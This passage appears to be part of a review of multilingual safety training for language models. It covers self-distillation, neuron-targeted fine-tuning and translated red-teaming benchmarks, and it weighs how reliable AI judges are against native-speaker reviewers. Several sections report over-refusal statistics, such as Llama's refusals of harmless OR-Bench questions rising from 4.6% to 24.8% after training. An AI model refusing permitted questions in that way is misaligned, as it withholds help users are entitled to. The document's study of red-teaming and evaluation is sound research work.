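Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use no prepared answers, even in English. They train one copy of a model, the student, to match another copy, the teacher. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This help makes the teacher more likely to identify the request as harmful, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The method gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs, which tend to be the ones that determine whether an answer is a refusal.

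Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. They counted both invalid and unsafe answers as failures, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the unsafe-response rates in most other studies. When the student model wrote the practice answers, the average failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

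Llama's scores on general knowledge and arithmetic across languages stayed level or rose slightly. By contrast, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced its knowledge score from 48.2% to 17.7%. Neither test measures whether the model refuses harmless questions.

The method can transfer only safeguards that the model already has, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these must be strong in the high-resource language. Not needing answers saves little money, since they estimate that generating the data with GPT-4o would cost $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference training. These sums are small for a large developer, so the more important advantage is avoiding errors in translated answers.

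### Eight hundred translated pairs

Like ordinary fine-tuning, *Who Transfers Safety?* and a follow-up study use harmful requests paired with safe answers, but they change only a small part of the model. Both translate 802 English examples into other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* finds the neurons that matter for harmful requests in English but not for ordinary requests, and trains only those. They make up less than 0.6% of the model's parameters.

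The study also ran this training on the English pairs alone, which directly measures what the translated pairs add. The table shows unsafe-response rates on MultiJail requests, averaged over English and six other languages.

| Model | Before training | English pairs only | English and translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

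English pairs helped Llama a great deal, did not help Qwen and made Gemma less safe. This resembles the erratic results of supervised fine-tuning on English and Italian, and supports the idea that example answers carry over less reliably than preference pairs.

Another run used training data in every language except Bengali. Llama's unsafe-response rate in Bengali fell from 66–73%, depending on the test, to 13–15%. With the translated Bengali pairs included, the rate fell to 6.0% on MultiJail and 0.6% on AdvBench-x, another set of harmful requests. Most of the improvement therefore came from other languages, but a few hundred pairs in Bengali removed more than half of the remaining unsafe answers. The study doesn't report whether 100 pairs would have done as well as 802.

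In the follow-up, *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train connected chains of neurons across layers instead of single neurons. On MultiJail, the average unsafe-response rate fell from 10.9% to 2.5% in Gemma 2 and from 31.9% to 5.0% in Llama 3.1.

#### How much the choice of neurons matters

Much of the benefit in both studies seems to come from the translated data rather than from finding the right neurons. Miao and colleagues compared their method with LoRA, the technique QLoRA builds on. With the same data, LoRA brought Gemma to the same 2.5% and Llama to 5.9%. The chosen pathways made a large difference only in Qwen3, where the rate was 8.3% with their method and 24.9% with LoRA.

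*Who Transfers Safety?* reports much worse results for LoRA, including a rise to 33.1% in Gemma. But it gives the same two LoRA figures for Gemma and Llama, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison is hard to rely on.

Training only a small part of the model helps preserve its other abilities. When *Who Transfers Safety?* retrained every parameter of Gemma, the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 79.0% to 12.9%. When the paper trained only the chosen neurons, the model scored 79.4%.

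The paper gives only a handful of examples of responses to harmless requests, such as a trained model that still gives a recipe for a dessert called a "chocolate bomb". It also warns that using English neurons as the anchor could impose English-speaking cultures' ideas of safety on other cultures.

### Machine-written data

The methods described so far use little data, but *How I Aligned Your Model* uses language models to produce it in bulk. Google's Gemma 4 turned each of 2,500 harmful English requests into a sentence with labelled blanks. It then translated the sentences into 43 other languages and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless details. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected results that were unnatural or had lost their meaning. This produced about 1.8 million requests, including harmless ones that closely resemble the harmful ones.

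The harmless requests address a weakness of the smaller methods, since the model trains on nearly the same sentence twice, once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer. Results on multilingual versions of HarmBench were mixed, both for unsafe answers and for refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | English arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
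| Apertus 8B | original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Apertus 8B | fine-tuning, then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, became both safer and more likely to help, and Llama became much safer with little increase in refusals. Both scored more than ten points lower in arithmetic. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in caused the drop, so a better mixture might avoid some of it. Llama's refusal rate also rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate set of supposedly harmless questions. This rise may be less serious than it looks, because the researchers' AI judge rated about 20% of those questions harmful, and if those ratings are correct, a well-behaved model would refuse them.

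The RefusEU experiments restored refusals in models that Meta had already safety-trained, which leaves open whether the data would work without that earlier training. The researchers partly answered this by applying their data to a version of Apertus that had only been pretrained. Its unsafe-response rate on the Aya red-teaming prompts fell from 12.2% to 0.1%, so training data in many languages can teach refusals to a model with no earlier safety training, at least for requests of this kind.

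This is the only method whose material was assessed by speakers of the languages. Safety experts, all native or fluent speakers, made 600 judgments across 11 languages and rated the requests 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but disputed about a third of the "harmless" ones. Each language had only one or two raters, and they judged the requests, not the trained models' answers. If a harmful Tamil request is labeled harmless, the training will teach the model to answer a request that a Tamil speaker would want it to refuse.

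AI models graded the answers in all the studies above. Bu and colleagues, for instance, report some of their largest gains in Kurdish and Pashto, but they report no check by anyone who reads either language.

### Data written by native speakers

None of these studies tests whether native-written data works better than translated data. A simple test would be to train one copy of a model on 800 Swahili requests and answers written by native speakers and another on 800 translated ones, then compare the two on the same harmful and harmless requests. Aakanksha and colleagues collected about 900 prompts per language from native speakers, so a native-written set need not be prohibitively expensive.

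In experiments by Bu and colleagues, translation quality hardly affected refusals but did affect general ability, which suggests that native writers would help more with that than with refusals. Qwen scored 52.7% on the multilingual knowledge test with GPT-4o's translations, 47.8% with those from an older open translation system, and 45.8% with deliberately damaged ones.

Translated examples also weakened the summaries in the study by Wu and colleagues. A developer with a limited budget can probably rely on translated examples to teach a model to refuse widely recognised harms. Native writers are more useful for ordinary answers and local harms.

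### Choosing a few languages to cover many

If training in one language helps others, a developer might reach dozens of languages by training in a few. The simplest approach is to choose one anchor language and train the model to behave the same way in the others. *MPO* (2025) trains the model to separate good answers from bad ones as clearly in each language as it does in the anchor. In tests on Llama 3.1, English worked well as the anchor, but Arabic, Swahili and Bengali gave no effective improvement. Arabic failed even though the model was safer in Arabic than in any language except English.

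Chinese is a plausible alternative to English as the anchor language for models pretrained on a lot of Chinese. In *MPO*'s tests, Chinese was the better anchor for Qwen2.5. Qin and colleagues found English slightly better for Qwen3, with a failure rate of 9.9% compared with 10.7% for Chinese. The anchor should be a language the model is already strong in.

An anchor language that produces safe answers may still leave users with answers in the wrong language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports this in RefusEU's single-language runs with Llama 3.1 8B. After training on English pairs, the model answered 41% of Czech requests in Czech and 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak. After training on Italian pairs, those shares were 92% and 79%.

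Safety training in a few languages also carries over to many others. Qin and colleagues trained on four languages, and the failure rate in Javanese, which was not one of them, fell from 39.4% to 5.1% in Llama 3. Miao and colleagues left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of training one at a time, and the average unsafe-response rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that languages outside its training set improved about as much as those in it.

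None of these experiments compares one group of four or five languages with another of the same size, so they don't show which group a developer should choose. The measures of similarity between hidden states that predicted transfer in the toxicity experiments might help with that choice. Swahili is the only Niger-Congo language on which any of the four smaller methods was tested, so their results give no evidence for Twi or Yoruba. None of the four was tested on Hausa or Amharic either.

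### Where pretraining sets the limit

*The Language Barrier* (2024) gave an early reason to doubt that safety data could close the gap. The researchers translated English training data into high- and low-resource languages and used it for supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. Safety improved in high-resource languages but much less in low-resource ones. They attributed the difference to pretraining, arguing that a model pretrained on little text in a language does not learn it well enough for later training to build on.

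The newer results show that this limit isn't fixed for refusals. Kurdish and Pashto have little text available, but the consistency loss brought the share of answers not graded as safe below 10% in both. The earlier models may have needed a different training method, not just more data.

Swahili provides a closer test, because Qin and colleagues applied the same method to several models with different abilities in the language. In Llama 3, the version in which the teacher writes the practice answers lowered the failure rate from 69.5% to 6.0%. In Qwen3, it fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Of that 63.8%, 57.1 percentage points were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe. Qwen3 reasoned safely in English about the Swahili requests but often couldn't produce a valid answer in Swahili, which more examples of refusals wouldn't fix. The most likely cause is thin pretraining in Swahili, though Qin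 and colleagues did not compare how much Swahili text each model was trained on.

English-only training may also carry over less well to low-resource languages in larger models. Bu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same English pairs. The share of safe Swahili answers rose from 17% to 41% in the smallest model, from 7% to 18% in the middle one and from 6% to 7% in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models develop more specialised regions for each language, so a change in English affects other languages less. RefusEU's results for the 70B model in Slovenian and Slovak fit this pattern. With the consistency loss, all three sizes gave safe answers to at least 85% of Swahili requests.

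A developer can tell which problem a model has by sorting its failures in a language into unsafe answers and invalid ones. Translated safety data is a sensible remedy if most failures are unsafe answers in fluent Swahili. If most are garbled, the model needs more Swahili text in pretraining, and the developer should repeat the safety tests afterwards, as the Yoruba results suggest.

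## Can translated tests and AI judges replace native-speaking reviewers?

Translated tests and AI judges can usually show whether a model's average safety in a language is good or bad, if plenty of text exists in that language. They are much less dependable for single requests and for low-resource languages. For example, a judge that handles Twi poorly may approve a model that also handles it poorly. Most of the evidence on transfer relies on translated tests or AI judges. In the experiments on Kurdish and Pashto, GPT-4o both translated the training requests and graded the answers.

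### Why so many tests are translations

Most safety tests are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. Datasets that include other languages mostly cover widely used ones. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 89.7% of datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced of six language classes, and only 7.7% included a language with virtually no digital footprint.

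To test a model in Yoruba or Javanese, researchers therefore often translate an English test, and at least eight papers in that review relied on software alone. Software has trouble with such translations. When Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) built *TukaBench*, a safety test in seven African languages, Google Translate did not reliably keep the marks above and below Yoruba letters, which distinguish otherwise identical words, and commercial language models often refused to translate harmful requests. The team used a specialised open model for Yoruba instead, and two translators per language corrected the results.

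### What native speakers found in MultiJail

MultiJail should be one of the better translated tests, because its makers used native speakers. Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 315 of its translations in their language, 945 in total, from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). They found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in total.

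One Bengali translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it, and models' answers to it counted as safe only 43% of the time. A tester who saw only that figure would conclude that Bengali safeguards against car theft were weak, although the Bengali request was no longer about stealing a car. The mistranslation may not fully explain the low score, however, because models did nearly as badly on the Thai version, which was not among the six severe mistranslations the team identified.

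Bad translations explain little of the overall pattern. In the Stanford formula, $\tau$ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language. Its correlation with automatic scores of translation quality was about −0.10, which means the scores explain about 1% of the variation. These scores only weakly matched the native speakers' ratings, with average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, and such noise makes any relationship look weaker than it is. But the native speakers' own ratings were even less related to $\tau$ (−0.01), although they came from only one person per language.

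Some well-translated requests were also unusually hard for models to handle safely. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali request asked for a named person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, a faithful translation sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the English. Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a plausible factor. To know whether 12 in 30 is high, they would need to count the mismatches in well-translated requests that models handled normally.

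These errors have a fairly small effect on the average score. The 40 bad translations make up 4.2% of the 945, so they could change the combined unsafe-response rate for the three languages by at most 4.2 percentage points, and probably changed it by much less. An error of that size wouldn't hide a gap between 5% in English and 25% in Bengali, but it could hide one between 3% and 5%.

The results are less reliable for single requests. The team found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme gaps, when about two would be expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the most extreme cases to choose material for further training. A developer who did so without first having a Bengali speaker read them could train a model to refuse questions about warming a car.

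### How to measure agreement with a judge

GPT-5.2 graded the answers in the Stanford study, and two of the paper's authors checked 300 of its grades, agreeing with 93.2% and 96.6% of them. Agreement rates like these overstate a judge's accuracy when most answers are safe. If a human reviewer marks 88 of 100 answers safe, a judge that marks every answer safe will agree with the reviewer 88% of the time.

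Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree. The other term, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a reviewer and a judge have graded the same 100 answers:

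| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: safe | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Reviewer: unsafe | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 96 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.96. By chance, both would say "safe" 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and "unsafe" 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time, so $p_e$ is about 0.79. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.81. For the judge that marks everything safe, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.88, so kappa is 0.

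GPT-5.2 agreed well with the two evaluators (kappa 0.80 and 0.83), but the evaluators read six of the ten languages through Google Translate. The study also reports kappa for each language, averaged here over the two evaluators.

| Language | Help with reading the answers | Kappa with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | none needed | 0.96 |
| Thai | native speaker | 0.80 |
| Chinese | native speaker | 0.73 |
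| Bengali | native speaker | 0.73 |
| Arabic, Korean, Swahili | Google Translate | 1.00 in each |
| Vietnamese | Google Translate | 0.88 |
| Italian | Google Translate | 0.82 |
| Javanese | Google Translate | 0.74 |

Agreement (kappa) between the GPT-5.2 judge and the human reviewers averaged 0.75 in the three languages reviewed by native speakers and 0.91 in the six where reviewers used Google Translate. A reviewer reading a machine translation may miss the same things as the judge, which would raise agreement without making the judge more accurate. The difference could also be due to chance, because each language had only 30 answers. If a reviewer marks three of 30 answers unsafe and the judge misses one of them, kappa drops from 1 to 0.78. The perfect agreement in Swahili is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 can grade Swahili, because no Swahili speaker took part.

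The choice of judge also changes the result. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade 9,450 answers. When Claude replaced the original judge, the unsafe-response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model. The three judges agreed least in Javanese and Bengali, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.66 and 0.68, compared with 0.78 in English. Three percentage points is as large as many of the gaps between languages that researchers want to measure, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

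### Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

A judge should give the same verdict on the same answer in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on five models, using matching questions and answers in 25 languages across five tasks. They treated each model's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and measured agreement across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which averaged about 0.3. Verdicts in European languages matched the English ones best. On maths questions in Telugu, Llama 3.3's verdicts had a kappa of 0.002 with its English verdicts. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

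An average kappa of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds because every answer in the test was correct. A good judge should accept nearly all of them, which leaves kappa little room to rise above chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions but had a kappa of only 0.14, because its few mistakes fell on different questions in different languages. The maths results are more troubling because the judges accepted only 56% to 85% of the correct solutions, and the kappas of 0.10 to 0.26 show that which ones they rejected depended heavily on the language.

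All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer test found similar inconsistency. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 for its starting judge on six datasets. The judge was most consistent on a dataset where it was only 56% accurate. Its kappa was 0.24 on the dataset where it was most accurate, at 74%. A judge can therefore make the same mistakes in every language, and a consistency test would not reveal them.

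In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy instead, and tested reward models as well as AI judges. They translated about 2,900 pairs of answers from English into 23 languages and counted how often each of 25 models preferred the better answer, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy outside English was about 3% lower on average for the AI judges, and more than 8% lower for conventional reward models and models trained with DPO.

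On pairs about safety, the ten best models were on average 6 percentage points less accurate than in English. Llama 3 70B did slightly better than in English, while a reward model built on Qwen 2 7B lost nearly 12 points. Accuracy also varied much more between languages in some models than in others. GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 82% and 85% in every language, whereas Tülu 2 13B scored 74% in German and 58% in Persian. Models did better where the translations were better, so part of the drop reflects Google Translate's mistakes. The test included no African languages.

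Training a judge only in English seems to make it less accurate in other languages than training it on many. *mR3* (2025) compares reward models trained on English data with others trained on multilingual data. The English-trained ones scored highest on the English test but lower than the others on the multilingual tests. The best multilingual model, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85.0% across the English and multilingual tests, slightly outscoring its 120-billion-parameter teacher model. Earlier experiments found that English ratings could improve summaries in Spanish or Russian. These findings are compatible because a reward model can make more mistakes in another language than in English and still be accurate enough to improve another model's answers.

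### Low-resource languages

Akinode and colleagues provide the most relevant check on a safety judge. For each of six African languages, three native speakers independently labelled 250 answers (1,500 in all), and the team compared GPT-4.1's labels with the majority label. The judge's agreement with the native speakers was lower in languages with fewer resources and in less commonly supported scripts, though Amharic is the only one of the six not written in the Latin alphabet. The team excluded answers that received three different labels. Those are probably the hardest to judge, so agreement on all 1,500 answers might have been lower.

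The labels available to a judge matter too. TukaBench has three: the model complied, it refused, or it "deflected", meaning it did neither, usually because it had misunderstood. GPT-3.5 complied with 39.9% of the test's requests in English and 38.1% in the African languages, so a judge that recorded only whether the model complied would find almost no difference. But refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8% and deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%, so poor comprehension had replaced most of the refusals.

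Few researchers check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or with reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. One paper built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English.

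Eight papers made no check, and three of those graded low-resource languages, including answers to questions in Yoruba. The only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. The review also describes a study in which GPT-4 judged texts in nine languages. When people disagreed about a text, GPT-4 tended to give it the higher score, especially in languages with fewer resources or non-Latin scripts. If safety judges have the same tendency, their mistakes will make models look safer than they are.

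### When the judge and the model share a weakness

A model that fails to recognise a harmful request in Twi may give a harmful answer, and an AI judge trained on similar data may miss the harm and pass the answer. This risk is greatest in low-resource languages. Few models can read them, so the model and its judge are more likely to be closely related. AI judges also tend to overrate their own text, according to Doğruöz and colleagues.

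In the RefusEU experiments on 12 European languages, the same two safety classifiers (models trained to label text as safe or unsafe), Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, selected the training pairs and graded the trained models. A pair entered the training data only if both classifiers marked the refusal safe and at least one marked the harmful answer unsafe. In grading, GPT-4o mini settled disagreements between them. If both classifiers failed to recognise some kind of harmful answer in Slovenian, pairs containing it would have been left out of the training data, and the trained model could have kept giving such answers without raising its measured unsafe-response rate.

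In a check on the requests, the classifiers and GPT-4o mini gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But the requests were written to be harmful, and two classifiers can often agree on such a one-sided sample even if they don't distinguish harmful from harmless requests very well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* mentions noticeable discrepancies between Llama Guard and PolyGuard. The manual audit covered only the training pairs, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers graded the trained models' answers correctly.

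Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in Twi, of which 100 are unsafe. If the judge recognises only 40 of those and wrongly marks nine safe answers unsafe, it counts 49 unsafe answers instead of 100. If the developer then trains the model on the judge's verdicts, the training would remove only the kinds of failure the judge recognises.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers that the judge recognises | 40 | 0 |
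| Unsafe answers that the judge misses | 60 | 60 |
| Safe answers that it marks unsafe | 9 | 9 |
| Unsafe-response rate according to the judge | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| True unsafe-response rate | 10% | 6% |

The judge's ratings show the rate falling by more than four-fifths, when it has actually fallen by two-fifths. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Fu and Liu found that in eight of ten comparisons, a majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the least consistent of the three. But if all three misread Twi in the same way, the vote will be wrong too.

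### Checking the judge with a small native-rated sample

Supporters of AI judges have a reasonable reply. Native speakers don't need to read every answer, because they can grade a small sample and use it to correct the judge. Doğruöz and colleagues recommend this for low-resource languages, along with an estimate of the statistical uncertainty. From the sample, a researcher calculates the judge's catch rate $c$ (the share of unsafe answers that it marks unsafe) and its false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of safe answers that it marks unsafe). If the judge reports an unsafe-response rate of $q$ on the full set, then

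$$\text{true rate} = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

In the example before training, $q$ is 0.049, $c$ is 0.4 and $f$ is 0.01, so the formula correctly gives 0.039 / 0.39, or 10%.

The correction fails if the developer reuses it after training. With $q$ at 0.009, the same $c$ and $f$ give an estimate of the true rate slightly below zero, although 6% of the answers are still unsafe. The catch rate changed because training removed the answers that the judge could catch. Native speakers therefore have to grade a fresh sample from each new version of the model.

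Small samples also give imprecise corrections. A random sample of 100 answers from the untrained model would contain about ten unsafe ones. If the judge caught four of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, which puts the corrected unsafe-response rate between about 5% and 35%. The native speakers' count of ten in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, so their count alone gives a better estimate when a judge is this weak. When a judge catches nearly everything, as GPT-5.2 may do in Korean or Italian, the correction is small, and the judge's verdicts on thousands of answers make the estimate more precise.

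A weak AI judge can still help native speakers find unsafe answers, since they can start with the ones it flags. They also need to read a random sample of the answers it passed, because any unsafe answers it missed will be among them.

Native speakers also make mistakes and disagree, partly because they may not know a text's dialect. The review advises researchers to document their graders' language skills and subject knowledge. In TukaBench, three speakers of each language grade independently, which makes disagreements visible. With only one rater per language, as in the MultiJail translation audit, there is no way to tell whether the translation is bad or the rater is strict.

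## Does general safety training prevent harms specific to one culture?

Safety training on widely recognised harms reduces harmful answers to requests aimed at a particular community, because many such requests resemble ones that are harmful anywhere. But native speakers still object to many answers that an AI judge accepts, and training can cover only local harms that somebody has already noticed.

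### What an outsider misses

The Filipino prompt about why the Badjao should not be educated contains no threat and no dangerous subject. A reader who has never heard of the Badjao can't tell whether the word names a people, a religious order or a kind of apprentice, but one who knows of their exclusion from school will see that the prompt presupposes the exclusion is justified. It is also a request for reasons, which a model that tries to be helpful may supply.

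The prompt belongs to the Aya red-teaming dataset (red-teaming means trying to draw harmful answers from a model to find its weaknesses). Aakanksha and colleagues collected 7,419 prompts for it from paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino. The writers worked from nine categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and violence. They translated their prompts into English without Google Translate and marked each as global (harmful everywhere) or local (harmful only in particular cultures). The local share was 34% overall, ranging from 19% of the Arabic prompts to 49% of the Filipino ones.

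These shares don't show how common local harms are, because the team set out to collect both kinds and warned in its instructions that many writers had mislabeled harms as global or local. The examples of local harm in the instructions also vary widely. A question about the best way to consume marijuana counts as local because many countries allow it. A mother's question about keeping her "little monkey" healthy counts as local because the word is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. A model should answer the mother without calling her child a monkey in Persian, and a test that counts refusals of harmful requests can't detect whether it does.

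### Training on one kind of harm and testing on the other

Aakanksha and colleagues expanded 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, into 5,457 safety examples. They mixed these with 30,000 general examples and used the mixture to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23. They worked in the six languages that both the dataset and the model supported. This excluded Serbian and Filipino, one of which had the largest share of local prompts.

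The team then trained some models on global safety examples only, some on local ones only and some on both. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to the human-written prompts. The table gives the unsafe-response rate on each kind of prompt. The original model's figures are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Training method | Safety examples | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
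| Original model | none | about 26% | about 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | global only | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | local only | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | both | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

With DPO, training on global examples cut harmful answers to local prompts by 59.3%, compared with 71.1% for training on local examples alone. Local examples also worked better on global prompts, where they cut harmful answers by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for global examples.

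A likely reason is that many local prompts combine a familiar kind of harm with a local target. One Hindi prompt asks how to threaten Dalits, whom the caste system long treated as untouchable, into leaving a school. A model that learns to refuse this prompt learns something about threats as well as about Dalits, and a model that has only learned to refuse threats can refuse it without knowing who Dalits are. That second model has much less to help it recognize the harm in a prompt asking why the Badjao should not be educated, which contains no threat.

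The evidence for an advantage from local examples is weaker than the headline figures suggest. After DPO, models trained on both local and global examples did no better than those trained on global examples alone, which is unexpected if local examples are so valuable. With supervised fine-tuning, local examples beat global ones on local prompts by only half a percentage point. The paper gives one figure for each setup, so a second training run might produce a different ranking. The averages also don't show that in French, harmful answers to local prompts increased after training, even though harmful answers overall fell.

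The experiment provides little evidence about English-only training, because even the global examples were developed from prompts that native speakers wrote in each of the six languages. A developer with only English data would lack both local-language data and local subject matter.

### How much GPT-4 missed

Native speakers also judged a sample of the answers, and they found far more harm than GPT-4 did.

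| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers | Agreement | Share of the native speakers' harmful answers that GPT-4 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% | about 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% | about 36% |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% | about 47% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% | about 40% |

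The last column is calculated from the other three. For the original model, GPT-4 and the native speakers disagreed on 33.2% of answers, and the native speakers marked 25.9 percentage points more as harmful. This means that only the native speakers marked about 29.6% of all answers as harmful, and only GPT-4 marked about 3.7%. Of every hundred answers, the native speakers marked about 57 as harmful, and GPT-4 also marked roughly 27 of those. The results are approximate because GPT-4's rates are averages over ten random samples.

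The agreement is modest after correction for chance, though Aakanksha and colleagues describe it as high. Cohen's kappa is about 0.37 for the original model and 0.44 for the one trained with fine-tuning and DPO. GPT-5.2 reached about twice that in the Stanford study.

GPT-4 and the native speakers ranked the four models in the same order, which is good evidence that the training helped. But after fine-tuning and DPO, the rate of harmful responses fell by 53% as judged by GPT-4 and by 46% as judged by the native speakers, whose rate remained above 30%. These models had been trained on safety examples in the users' own languages, including examples of local harms, so general safety training alone would be unlikely to do better.

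The comparison between local and global training relies only on GPT-4's ratings, since the native speakers didn't rate the models trained on only one kind of harm. GPT-4 rated 7.6% of one DPO model's answers to local prompts as harmful, and 10.7% of the other's. The two models would actually be equally harmful on these prompts if GPT-4 caught 28% of the first model's harmful answers and 40% of the second's. The share it caught differed by at least those 12 points between the original and fine-tuned models in the table.

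Because GPT-4 also picked the better answers for training, the models may share its blind spots, as in the RefusEU experiments. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that AI judges may be poorly calibrated for local harms. Separate human ratings for local and global prompts would test this, but the paper reports only combined ratings.

### Local names in familiar requests

*How I Aligned Your Model*, a study of newer models, took translated HarmBench requests and changed only their details, replacing generic ones with local groups, institutions or events. These came from "cultural cards", lists that one AI model wrote for each language and another checked.

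Most models gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests included local details. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 5.3% of the translated requests and 2.6% of the localised ones, and Apertus 70B's rate fell from 13.0% to 6.0%. The smaller Apertus 8B's rate rose slightly, from 10.1% to 12.2%.

Local details still exposed failures that generic ones did not. When the researchers kept the rest of the wording fixed, the local and generic versions of the requests produced unsafe answers about equally often. But of the requests that failed in at least one version, only 40% to 45% failed in both, and about 45% of the rest failed only with local details. A tester who used only generic details would therefore have missed about a quarter of the failing requests.

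Local culture probably doesn't explain all of these extra failures, because swapping one generic detail for another also changes the result. The researchers found that testing a request with only one set of details misses about half of the requests that fail with at least one set. Comparing two generic versions with each other would show how much of the difference is specific to local names. Every request also started out in English, so the experiment measures how models handle known harms with local details added. Oppong and colleagues similarly rewrote English requests to suit local usage.

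### Antisemitism in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, studied that prejudice, which exists in many countries but takes a particular form in Persian. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), its researchers wrote eight prompts about that year's war with Iran. In March they gave each prompt to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, ten times in English and ten times in Persian.

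ADL concluded that all four chatbots named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. One prompt used a common Persian adjective that means roughly "Jewlike" and describes someone with bad qualities. When the researchers asked in English whether American conduct towards Iran was "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. In Persian, Gemini mostly discussed national interests and military strategy. Grok's English answers firmly rejected the claim that President Trump was a puppet of the Jews, while one Persian answer denied it only "in the strictest sense".

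Gemini evidently had the relevant knowledge, at least when it read the word in English. ADL argues that a model that can explain something accurately in English almost certainly has the knowledge to do so in Persian. If so, the problem resembles the Bashkir results, where the model could refuse but the requests rarely triggered a refusal.

Some of the differences between the English and Persian answers were unrelated to culture. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and several Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun.

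The study is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size, because ADL published example answers but no rates. It reports 800 answers, but eight prompts run ten times on four models in two languages would give 640. Ten prompts would give 800, and one of the study's tables refers to a tenth prompt. Gemini translated the Persian answers for analysis, and a native speaker reviewed only 20 randomly chosen answers, plus some key ones. ADL wrote the prompts with a conspiracy-minded user in mind, so the findings may not apply to neutral questions.

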